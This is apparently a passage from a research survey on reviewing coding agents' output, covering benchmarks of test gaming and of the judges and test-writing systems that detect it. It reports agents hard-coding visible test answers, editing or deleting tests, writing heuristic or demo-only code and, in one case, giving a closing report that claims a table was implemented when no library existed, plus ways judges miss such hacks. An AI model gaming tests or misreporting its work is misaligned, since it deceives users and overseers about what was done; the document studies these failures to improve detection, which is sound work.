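Stronger tests can be too strict, because their writers usually start from the project's own fix. Shen and colleagues took their labels from the *SWE-ABS* tests, then rechecked all 90 and changed eleven, including seven where the failing test checked a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function. Even after these corrections, a model that compared the tests with the issues classified the tested behaviour as clearly required for only 6 of the 55 faulty patches, and as not required for 32. Only one model made this comparison, but the result suggests that some of the reviewer's apparent misses were reasonable decisions.

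Tests can also be broken. In the review study that Farrag replicated, the released tests for one set of Python exercises contained checks that never ran. All 533 reference programs passed, and so did 252 of the faulty ones. Mahmud found six "faulty" hardware modules that failed only because of how the simulator worked. Before he removed them, they accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed.

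Such errors can change a result substantially. Farrag measured an over-rejection rate of 16.0% on the labels from his first audit when reviewers had to explain and fix what they rejected. The rate fell to 5.9% after he looked for real defects in the rejected programs. The lower figure may be too low, because he searched mainly among programs that reviewers had rejected. Rechecking only the labels a reviewer disagrees with can change them only in the reviewer's favour, so Shen and colleagues rechecked every label.

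Human labels can cover things that tests don't, such as whether a change fits the project. But people also reject code for reasons other than faults, as METR's maintainers did with patches that were only untidy. They also miss faults. If the paid reviewers whom CriticGPT outperformed had supplied the labels, some of its correct findings would have been scored as false alarms.

Researchers who plant faults know what reviewers should find, but planted faults tend to be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared real bugs with small artificial changes in the same 42 designs. Across twelve models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap in ordinary software, where the reviewers' F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, was 92% lower on real samples alone. Mahmud's comparison is better evidence,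 because F1 also changes with the share of faulty code and the 2026 paper's real samples differed from its artificial ones in more than the type of bug.

Scoring reviewers on planted faults also assumes that the original code had no faults. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark of security faults planted in public code, acknowledges that its scoring penalises a reviewer for finding a real fault that was already there.

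Model judges can label thousands of cases, but a judge may miss the same problems as the reviewer, especially if both are the same model. Giving the judge information that the reviewer lacked helps. Mahmud used two judges from different companies to check whether reviewers had rejected faulty modules for the right reason. The judges saw the correct version and the failed simulation as well as the reviewer's explanation, and a person checked every explanation that they labelled as false. Reviewers had named the real defect in 94% of the faulty modules they rejected. But Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the faulty modules, correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. Rejecting a faulty patch for the wrong reason still blocks it, but is of little use to a coding agent that has to repair the code from the reviewer's findings.

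### Comparing at equal cost

A comparison between reviewed and unreviewed work also has to account for the compute used by the review, because the extra compute alone might explain any improvement. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, gives the example of a model that writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it three times. This takes seven calls, so the fair comparison is with seven separate attempts and a vote for the most common answer. In all 18 of his comparisons at equal compute, methods in which a model inspected its own work scored lower than repeated attempts, although only two of the differences remained significant after his strictest statistical correction. He used small models on mathematics problems, so the result may not hold for large coding agents.

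Studies of code offer some similar evidence. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) found that independent attempts gave better accuracy for the money than an agent on 216 programming-contest problems. In *CodeTeam*, when Wang et al. (2026) gave a single agent as much compute as their team of planning, coding and checking agents, the team's lead in tests passed shrank to about 2.5 percentage points.

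But more compute doesn't always explain the gain. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted the cost of the agent, the reviewer and all revisions on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. When the wrapper blocked the agent from finishing and prompted it to keep working, the cost rose to between 1.60 and 1.76 times that of an ordinary run, and accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points. With a separate reviewer, the cost was 1.13 to 1.25 times that of an ordinary run, and accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points. This is good evidence that a separate reviewer can be a better use of compute than more self-checking. It doesn't show that review is better than a fresh second attempt, which was not among the 17 designs compared.

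Comparisons of reviewers also depend on how researchers count cost. Mirzaei counts only the text that a model generates. That would understate the cost of a reviewer that reads an entire repository and answers with one word, so a comparison of code reviewers should include the text they read. Xiang and colleagues divide the total extra cost by the number of fixes minus the number of regressions. If a review costs $0.30 per task and produces ten fixes and four regressions in 100 tasks, each net fix costs $5. A team can compare that figure with the cost of gaining an extra success through a second attempt.

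A second attempt is useful only if the wrapper can identify the better attempt. Voting works for mathematics because correct answers match, but two correct patches rarely contain the same code. Researchers can pick the better patch with hidden tests, but that gives the baseline an advantage it wouldn't have in daily use. A wrapper using the three visible tests could not distinguish the hard-coded date parser from a real one, since both would pass.

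## Benchmarks of test gaming and of judges that detect it

Choosing between attempts by their visible test scores can make the result worse. In one run described in *SpecBench*, a coding agent had to write a C compiler, and a search program kept whichever version passed the most visible tests. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of them. For a later version, the agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% by looking up the answers, so the search program chose it. On the hidden tests, the real compiler passed 43% and the lookup table passed none.

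Some benchmarks measure how often coding agents game tests, and others measure how well a judge (a reviewer model that decides whether work is gamed) detects it. A company considering paying for a reviewer needs both measurements. Developers also use judges' verdicts to block gamed code in teams of agents and to penalise gaming during training.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

SpecBench has 30 tasks, which range from writing a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to writing an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The specification tells the agent that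 people will combine the features, and each task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests. A program that does what the specification describes should therefore pass both sets.

In symbols, the gap between the two pass rates is:

```
Δ = s_val − s_test

s_val  = share of the visible tests that the program passes
s_test = share of the hidden tests that the program passes
```

For the lookup table, Δ is 0.97 − 0 = 0.97, or 97 percentage points. For the real compiler, it is 0.53 − 0.43 = 0.10. The gap has to be read together with the hidden score, because a program that passes no tests also has a gap of zero.

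The researchers tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. They combined each agent with three search programs, which decide which version of the code the agent should improve next. Over about 2,000 runs, nearly every combination came close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search program.

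The gap grows with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, but the gap was present even in the strongest model.

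Two remedies didn't reliably help. Giving agents more steps often left the gap unchanged or widened it. Adding visible tests that combine features reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler. The researchers think that extra tests help when an agent can do the task and lacks only the information, and that they can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right.

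The researchers call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Code whose features worked separately but not together was much more common. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that groups rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The researchers themselves say the agent wasn't deliberately hacking in this case.

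They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, without using SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Its developers had tested it on a large collection of valid programs, so they had never checked whether it rejected invalid ones. In the C compiler task, 61 of the 299 hidden tests check that the compiler rejects invalid code, whereas the visible tests cover language features such as arithmetic and pointers. Some of the gap on this task could therefore come from the lack of visible tests for invalid code rather than from gaming.

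An earlier version of the same research tested a simple form of review, in which the agent's own model read the history of the run after every improvement and looked for signs of exploitation. Agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors, and a result counted as hacking if the program ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up the training of a whole model. This happened in 78.5% of runs without review and 59.1% with it. But on ten algorithm problems, the hacking rate was higher with review (64.8%) than without it (44.1%). On the graphics tasks, reviewing after a random 15% of steps seemed to help, while reviewing after 10% or 20% did not. This inconsistency suggests a lot of noise, so the figures are weak evidence that self-review has any effect.

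### Perfect scores without the requested library

A hidden test can also miss gaming completely. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked agents to rebuild a table component from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface parts, in a different web framework. The result had to be a library that other programs could import. Both agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5.

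The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser as a user would, for example by clicking a column header to sort the rows. A library has no web page of its own, so the tests need a demo page that uses it. In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but they couldn't read the tests' code. In half of these twelve runs, the prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

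Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. Eleven of the twelve runs with access to the tests scored 221 or 222. The researchers examined four parts of the table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the agent had written at least one of these parts directly into the demo page. Across those seven runs, 12 of the parts written into the demo page also had a version in the library that the demo never used, and eight had no working version there. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library. In its closing report, it described the table as implemented and mentioned the 222 passed tests.

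To confirm these findings, the researchers replaced a function in the library with one that does nothing and ran the tests again. If the tests still pass, they aren't using the library. In one GPT-5.5 run with a perfect score, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the replacement. In a Claude run with the same score, 12 of the 29 failed. This check requires no judgment about the code, but somebody has to think of it. Writing more browser tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would all go through the demo page.

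Two of Claude's six runs with access to the tests had the problem, both without the cautionary prompt. Five of GPT-5.5's six runs had it, including two with the cautionary prompt. In the sixth, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, delivered a real library and scored 161. There were only three runs for each combination of model and prompt, and the two prompts also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is or whether a warning prevents it.

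Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because a correct library would have passed every test and the agents couldn't read the answers. It still counts as gaming in the broader sense. Access to the tests also seems to have affected work that the tests didn't cover. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access, and none in any of its six runs with access.

### Cheating on contest problems

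SpecBench and the library experiment both involve large programs, where it is hard to tell gaming from failure. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) uses short programs instead. The benchmark, which first appeared in November 2025, contains 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agent works for up to ten minutes in a folder with the problem statement, a template for the solution, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. It can read and change all four files, so it can copy the expected answers into its program or weaken the tests. The researchers withheld 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent.

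Nine of the problems were ambiguous, because their tests contained errors or rejected answers that the problem statement allows. The results for the other 145 were:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Answers copied into the program | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
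| Tests changed | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Test file deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

A heuristic solution has some real logic but doesn't solve the general problem. For example, it might compute the answer for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking.

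Clear cheating was therefore rare when an honest solution was possible. It was much more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where Codex copied answers into its program four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is large. An honest program can hardly pass some of these tests, so an agent that keeps trying to pass them will eventually have to cheat. Unfair tests in a company's repository may lead to more gaming.

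Rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare for the same reason. ImpossibleBench (2025) changes tests so that they contradict the task, so a model can pass only by cheating. Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time on ImpossibleBench and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%, compared with 44% and 33% on their own ambiguous problems. They suggest that models are more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses longer tasks that can be solved honestly and measures how often agents take a shortcut anyway.

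The three agents in the table use models from 2025. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, all in the same simpler setup. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones gamed less, but there was no clear trend over time across all companies. The researchers can't rule out that the cheating has moved to harder tasks. SpecBench's gap grows with program length, which is consistent with this, though most of that gap isn't deliberate cheating.

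### Three ways to detect it

Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors. The first is a rule that flags any program that passes all the visible tests but fails at least one hidden test. The second is a rule that flags any change to the test files. The third is a model judge that classifies the final program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. The judge is given the problem statement, the program and a list of typical cheats, but not the tests or the trace.

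On the clear problems, GPT-5 had no known misses among the Codex and Claude Code submissions and raised one false alarm, on a legitimate program that contained an adjustable setting. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors on these problems. With the ambiguous problems included, GPT-5 missed about 17% of the cases and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other programs. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case, and the judge had no way to detect that the test case was wrong.

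The hidden tests were less useful. Across all three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and the other four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The rule also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and hidden test. Two of its three programs with copied answers failed the visible tests, so the rule didn't apply to them. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added very little to the judge.

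Hidden tests are still cheaper than a judge, and an agent can't influence their results by writing a persuasive comment in its code. On the clear problems, no program with copied answers passed all the hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues therefore suggest using the tests as a first filter in large studies and having the judge review only what they flag. But this filter would miss heuristics that pass every test, as well as failed attempts at cheating.

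The detector for changed test files raised six alarms, all about Gemini CLI. In five cases the agent had deleted the test script after its program passed, probably because it had been trained to clean up temporary files. In the sixth it had changed the script and removed the time limit. All six programs were correct, so rejecting them would have blocked good work. A wrapper might do better to restore the original tests and run them again. According to *TestJack*, the SWE-bench Pro benchmark does this before it grades a patch, so editing those tests doesn't affect the grade.

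The judge is probably less accurate than its results suggest. The researchers read all 27 submissions that a detector had flagged as suspicious, but only a sample of the rest. A cheating program that every detector missed would probably count as honest, so the judge's catch rate is a best case. The comparison of judges also included only 12 confirmed cases of gaming, too few to say which model is best. Contest problems are also about the easiest thing to judge, since they have precise statements and short solutions. METR used a judge on longer tasks and got the same miss rate but a higher false alarm rate (4.6%). ImpossibleBench also found that judges did considerably worse on SWE-bench's large repositories than on contest problems.

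### Judging whole sessions

Judges do worse on long sessions. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a dataset of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 268 of which include a hack. The paper lists 54 kinds of hack, including weakened tests, altered time limits, solutions copied from the web and code with so many comments that it looks more thorough than it is.

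Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the conversations, including the user's messages and the tool output, with instructions to make each hack subtle but detectable. Three software engineers then checked them and accepted about 81%. The conversations average 26 messages, so they contain far more of the agent's explanations than a contest program does.

The researchers gave each judge either one conversation at a time or a group of five or ten to compare. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single conversations and 63% in groups. Deshpande and colleagues define this rate as a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest conversations. *SpecBench* misreports it as the share of hacks that the model caught. If half of the conversations contained a hack, random guessing would score about 50%. The researchers varied that proportion, so the comparison is rough, but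 45% is clearly a poor result.

When Claude Opus 4.5 judged conversations one at a time, it never flagged an honest one, but it caught very few hacks. It improved by 34 points when it saw ten conversations together. Comparing sessions seems to help models recognise what is unusual. A wrapper normally has only one session to review, so it would need to run several attempts at the same task to get this benefit. The judges also did better when most of the conversations in a group were honest, which is encouraging for daily use if gaming is rare.

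Judges were much better at identifying manipulated tests and hard-coded answers than hacks they could recognize only by understanding the user's intent, such as misuse of tools or of leaked information. Scores for how well each judge's description matched the correct category were between 0.6 and 0.95 for the first group and between 0 and 0.4 for the second.

In a sample of the judges' reasoning, the researchers found that judges often accepted a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted it, and tended to excuse an agent that described its shortcut openly. Neither is a good reason, because the user may not have noticed the problem. This supports removing the agent's explanations before a reviewer sees the trace, although the researchers didn't test that.

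Adding a second judge may not help much. The three best models gave the same verdict in about 91% of cases, about as often as a single model repeated its own verdict on a second run. Models from different companies apparently tend to miss the same things.

Some of the low scores may reflect a disagreement about definitions. TRACE counts repeated code, needless blank lines and long variable names as possible hacks, and it criticizes judges for often dismissing badly built solutions as poor engineering. Many programmers would agree with the judges. Writing a clumsy program that does what the user wanted isn't gaming a test, unless the program's style was being graded.

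Still, the judge that missed almost no cheats in EvilGenie's contest programs belongs to the same model family as one that did badly on long conversations. The two tests differ in the kinds of hack, the length of the material and how the researchers obtained their labels, so it isn't clear which of these explains the gap. In any case, a company shouldn't expect a reviewer that reads hours of agent activity to match the EvilGenie results.

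### Writing tests to expose faults

*TestJack* (October 2026) describes a judge that must support its verdict with a test, rather than only giving an opinion from reading the code. The judge examines only patches that have already passed all of a benchmark's official tests.

An agent sets up three copies of the repository: one with the patch, one with the benchmark's reference solution, and one with neither. It splits the task description into requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It then searches the patch for signs of gaming, code that the official tests never run, and ordinary bugs. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test, which must fail on the patch and pass on the reference solution.

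A second agent then reviews these tests against the task description alone and rejects any that check something the description doesn't require. This removes tests for arbitrary details of the reference solution, such as the wording of an error message. TestJack counts the patch as refuted if it fails at least one valid test.

Using GPT-5.5, the system refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing patches from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Treating these as failures would reduce the share of attempts counted as solving their task from 50.6% to 33.2%.

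| Benchmark | Passing patches | Refuted |
| :- | :- | :- |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The refutation rate on DeepSWE is nearly six times that on SWE-bench Verified, even though DeepSWE's developers wrote tests specifically for each task, which was supposed to make them better than those of older benchmarks. DeepSWE's tasks are longer, which leaves more requirements for the tests to miss. The rate also depends on how strict the audit is. On SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-Proof* rejected 26.8% of passing patches and TestJack rejected 7.6%, though the two studies examined patches from different agents.

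A refuted patch isn't necessarily a gamed one. One task was to make the music server Navidrome store the locations of album images in its database. GPT-5.6 wrote the code to collect the images but never created the database column for their locations. The patch passed because the only test that counted checked only the collection code. The omission is serious, but there is no sign that the agent tried to exploit the test.

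A patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, looks more like gaming. The task was to move readers' notes from one book record to another without deleting conflicting notes, and to report how many couldn't be moved. The official test had only one conflict. GPT-5.6's code reports one failure however many conflicts there are, and abandons the whole move if it finds any. The patch failed both tests that TestJack's agent wrote, one with several conflicts and the other with one conflict and one note that was free to move.

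A full audit is expensive, at roughly $9 per patch (calculated from the costs in the paper) on the three benchmarks where the researchers also tried a shorter version. The shorter version audits up to three patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the other patches for that task. It found 72.4% of the faults that the full audit had found, at 15.4% of the cost. But it also refuted many patches that the full audit had accepted, and only about half of its refutations agreed with the full audit. The researchers attribute this mainly to vague task descriptions. Tests that *SWE-ABS* wrote in advance, without seeing any patches, found only 9.9% of the faults that the full audit had found, which suggests that it helps a great deal to see the patches before deciding what to test.

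This is good evidence that passing tests is a weak guarantee, but it is less informative about how well a reviewer would do in practice. TestJack checks its own tests against a correct solution. A company that asks an agent for a new feature doesn't have one, so the reviewer's mistaken tests would be harder to spot. The 34.4% also isn't a catch rate, because the researchers had no independent list of the faulty patches. TestJack will have missed some faults, and some of its refutations may be mistaken, since a model made the final decision about which tests were fair.

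### Crude and subtle cheats

The detectors differ in what they can find. Nobody has run all of them on the same patches, so some entries below are inferences from what each detector examines.

| What the agent does | Check for changed tests | Hidden tests | Judge that reads the final program | Agent that writes new tests |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Edits or deletes tests | Yes | Only if the program is also wrong | No | Yes, if it inspects the whole patch |
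| Copies the visible answers into the program | No | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Writes code that works only for typical inputs | No | Sometimes | Often, in short programs | If it tries the right input |
| Builds features that fail in combination | No | If the tests combine them | Unknown | If it combines them |
| Puts the working code in a demo and leaves the library unused | No | No, if they run through the demo | Unknown | If it tests the library directly |

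Crude cheats are the easiest to handle. A wrapper can restore edited tests automatically, and a single new input will usually expose copied answers, as a fourth date would expose the date parser. These cheats were also rare in both EvilGenie and SpecBench, so a reviewer that catches only them would prevent few faults. Subtle failures are more common and need a reviewer that knows the requirements and can run code. Even then, a hidden or new test helps only if it exercises the part of the program that doesn't work.

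People also disagree about how to label subtle cases. Claude Code's gaming rate on EvilGenie's clear problems is 2.1% if only copied answers count as gaming, and about 23% if heuristics count too. A user who wanted a general solution would call a heuristic a failure, but one who wanted the agent's best effort might welcome it. Gabor and colleagues also point out that correcting a wrong test can be right, even though a detector can't distinguish it from sabotage.

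In another borderline case, the tests required different numbers of decimal places for different answers, with no rule for how many. The agent's program calculated the correct value, then compared it with the known answers to choose the format. GPT-5 called this a hack, but the human reviewers disagreed because the program had solved the problem.

On TRACE, the engineers' agreement about whether a conversation contained a hack was fairly high, at 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary agent sessions, because the researchers had asked for detectable hacks and then removed the conversations that the engineers rejected.

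Vague requests cause much of the remaining disagreement. Among DeepSWE's 113 tasks, TestJack identified 29 with at least one requirement that the description doesn't state and that most models skip. TestJack doesn't penalize patches for missing these requirements. In one such task, all 30 audited patches interpreted a setting differently from the reference solution, and both interpretations fit the description. This rule is reasonable but could excuse a real fault that most models share.

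Even the Open Library patch isn't a completely clear case. The task description said that an example with a conflict should count as "one failure" and that notes should remain unchanged when there is a conflict. A programmer could read this as permission to cancel the whole move and report a single failure. TestJack therefore doesn't claim that the agent meant to cheat, and it recommends that the description say explicitly what the number should count.

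## Experiments on judging whether a patch does what was asked

Whoever asked for the Open Library change needs to know whether the patch works, regardless of what the agent intended. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues studied when a weaker model can reliably make this kind of judgment about a stronger coding agent's work. They gave the same reviewers different evidence about the same patches.

### Real traces and controlled cases

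The researchers collected 411 traces of agents working on real software issues. They labelled each trace by running the project's official tests, which they hid from the agents. The core set is the 154 GPT-5.4 traces, which include the Django case. Of the 101 faulty traces in this set, 76 omit something, 9 break a feature that used to work, and 16 contain no code changes. Another set has 59 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44 of them faulty.

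The other 198 traces come from GPT-5.4 working in nine other programming languages and from Claude Sonnet 5 working in Python. They contain 61 correct patches and 137 submissions with no code changes. They can show whether a reviewer accepts correct patches, but not whether it finds faults in a real patch, so all the evidence about faulty patches comes from Python projects. The failure rates don't measure the agents' ability well, because each agent had only twelve turns. In one trace, Claude spent all twelve searching and reading, and submitted nothing.

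The researchers also built 101 controlled cases. For 34 of these, they took a correct patch and deleted one necessary piece, such as an import or a branch that handles a special case, so they knew exactly what a reviewer should find. Another 37 are correct reference patches, and the last 30 are a pilot set.

The six reviewer models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. All are from earlier or smaller tiers than GPT-5.4 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Each reviewer judged each trace five times, answering accept, reject or uncertain, and the majority answer was its verdict.

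### The patch alone

Reviewers given only the issue and the patch accepted almost everything. On the 32 traces the researchers used to design their methods, Llama accepted all nine omissions, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the faults.

In all five votes, Llama accepted the Django patch, which lets the number 1 past a check for True or False. When Llama got the full trace instead, its majority verdict was "uncertain". The trace shows that the agent's command to run its new test found no tests to run and that the agent finished anyway, but a reviewer has to notice this warning sign among all the other output and work out what it means. The full trace was not the best input for any of the six reviewers, and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B caught only 17% of the omissions with it.

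Newer models judge better from the patch alone, but still not well. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judges on patches for 250 SWE-bench issues. The patches came from 35 versions of one simple agent, most of them using different models. GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed patches from the median version, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66%. GPT-6 Sol was also stricter on patches that passed, rejecting 22% of them.

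On the same issues, the judges also accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 percentage points higher than from the weaker half. Li later found the same pattern with OpenHands. A company that tests its reviewer on an old agent may therefore overestimate how many of a new agent's faults the reviewer will catch. However, overly strict tests may have rejected some correct patches from the stronger agents, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

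Li also expected judges to accept more failed patches if they saw the agent's closing message along with the patch. A randomised test found no detectable effect, though the message may still be unreliable.

### Organised notes

A wrapper can organize the material before the reviewer reads it. Guo and colleagues wrote a program that grouped the changed code, listed the task's requirements, marked each requirement as addressed, questionable or unknown, and flagged possible risks. These notes go beyond the agent's own account, but they aren't execution evidence, because the program didn't run anything to check them.

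For the Django patch, the notes included a remark that the new check might behave surprisingly for 0 and 1. Llama now correctly rejected the patch in all five votes. But the notes also included warnings about correct patches. The warnings for one, a fix to a PHP formatting tool, were that the agent had edited test files and that its logs contained failures. The agent had edited the files to add two new tests, and the failures occurred because the testing program wasn't installed.

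As a result, the notes mostly made reviewers more suspicious of all patches, so they caught more faulty ones but also rejected more good ones. On the 122 core traces not used for design, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the faulty patches and rejected 62% of the good ones. None of the six reviewers had a J above 0.10, which is as poor as the results in Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment.

The controlled cases suggest that the reviewers had lacked a specific hint about what to look for. On 15 patches that lacked a piece of logic, GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 53% to 100% when the notes named the missing piece, and Llama's rose from 7% to 100%. An empty section with the same heading didn't produce this gain. Even a weak reviewer can use a correct hint, but in daily use nobody knows in advance which piece is missing.

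### Official test results

The researchers next gave the reviewers the results of the official tests. They tried two formats, one with the unchecked warnings and one without, and used the 32 design traces to choose the better format for each reviewer. The table shows the results on the other 122 traces.

| Reviewer | Catch rate with notes | Over-rejection with notes | Catch rate with official results | Over-rejection with official results |
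| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 got a perfect score when it was shown the official test results, but those results also determined the labels. It only had to repeat them, which a one-line script could do. Guo and colleagues present the experiment as an upper bound on what weak reviewers could do with decisive evidence. A deployed system doesn't have the official results.

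Qwen 2.5 72B still rejected 47% of the good patches, even though its input included the passing test results. The researchers examined 198 mistaken rejections from a repeat of this test and found that 173 contradicted the evidence they quoted. Llama made the same mistake on the PHP patch, rejecting it in all five votes and claiming that tests had failed while mostly quoting lines that reported a pass. The researchers think the issue's description of the old bug misled it. Telling Qwen to treat the test results as decisive didn't solve the problem. A wrapper that has a clear test result should therefore act on it instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

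Reviewer size didn't predict quality. With organised notes, the smallest reviewer caught 70% of the faults but rejected 75% of the good patches, while Qwen3 235B caught 28% and rejected 19%. The models also differ in age and training, so this comparison doesn't show that a stronger reviewer is a waste of money. A stronger reviewer may well help within one model family. When Farrag had models review short programs, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of those labelled correct, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

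### A review cascade without official tests

A deployed reviewer has to produce its own evidence. Guo and colleagues built a cascade of checks for this, which starts with the least resource-intensive check and stops as soon as one gives a verdict.

The cascade first rejects any submission that contains no code changes. This rule is needed because Llama accepted 64 of the 137 empty submissions when it was given only the patch.

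Static analysis then checks the code, without running it, for errors such as undefined names. The cascade rejects a patch only if the patch introduced the error. Without this condition, it would have rejected two correct patches in the design set for existing errors.

If the patch gets through, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a test from the issue and the patch. The cascade runs this test on the unpatched code and keeps it only if it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing. A test that passes on the unpatched code would also pass if the agent had done nothing, so neither it nor a test that fails because a package isn't installed can show that the agent did the task. Gemini gets up to three attempts to produce a usable test.

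In one Django issue, for example, uploaded files received different access permissions depending on how Django had handled them. The generated test checked that the permissions were always the same. It failed on the old code, which gave one file more restrictive permissions, so the cascade kept the test. The test then passed on the patched code, and the cascade correctly accepted the patch.

The rule also discards some useful tests. In the date-parser example, a test that calls the public function with only a file name reveals the broken interface, but the cascade would discard it because it passes on the old code. A wrapper needs a separate check for behaviour that must stay the same, such as rerunning every test that passed before the patch.

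The cascade accepts a patch if a usable test passes and rejects it if the test still fails. If there is no usable test, Llama votes on the patch five times and may abstain.

### How well the cascade worked

The researchers finalized the design and then ran the cascade once on 121 of the remaining core traces. It gave a verdict on 89% of them, and 33% of those verdicts were wrong. It caught 76% of the faulty patches but also rejected 66% of the good ones. On the Gemini traces, it caught 80% of the faulty patches and rejected 67% of the good ones.

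These rates imply that the cascade accepted 19 patches, of which only 4 were good. Since 32 of the 121 patches were good to begin with, an accepted patch was no more likely to be correct than one picked at random. A team that merged only the accepted patches would also lose most of the good ones.

Llama made 19 of the cascade's 21 false rejections. The automatic checks settled only 36 traces, so Llama judged the other 85, abstaining on 13. A current model in its place might do much better, but the researchers didn't test one.

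The generated tests were more reliable when they failed than when they passed. A patch that failed its generated test was faulty 82% of the time (reject precision), but a patch that passed was good only 30% of the time (accept precision). Guo and colleagues explain that a single test covers only a small part of what an official test suite does. In another Django task, the generated test checked one of the places where the bug appeared, and the patch passed it but failed the official tests. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) warns of the same problem and adds that such a test can steer an agent towards a partial repair.

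The mix of faulty and correct patches also explains much of this difference. About 70% of the patches with code changes in this run were faulty, so random rejections would have been right about 70% of the time and random acceptances about 30%. A failing test was therefore somewhat informative, while a passing test gave the cascade almost no information. Both figures would change with a better agent, even if the tests stayed the same.

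A test can fail a correct patch because it is too strict. One generated test failed on the agent's patch and on the project's own fix. TestJack's check against a reference solution would have caught this, but a deployed cascade has no reference solution. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for generated tests, therefore measures whether they reproduce the issue, accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. The cascade's own filter checks only whether a test reproduces the issue.

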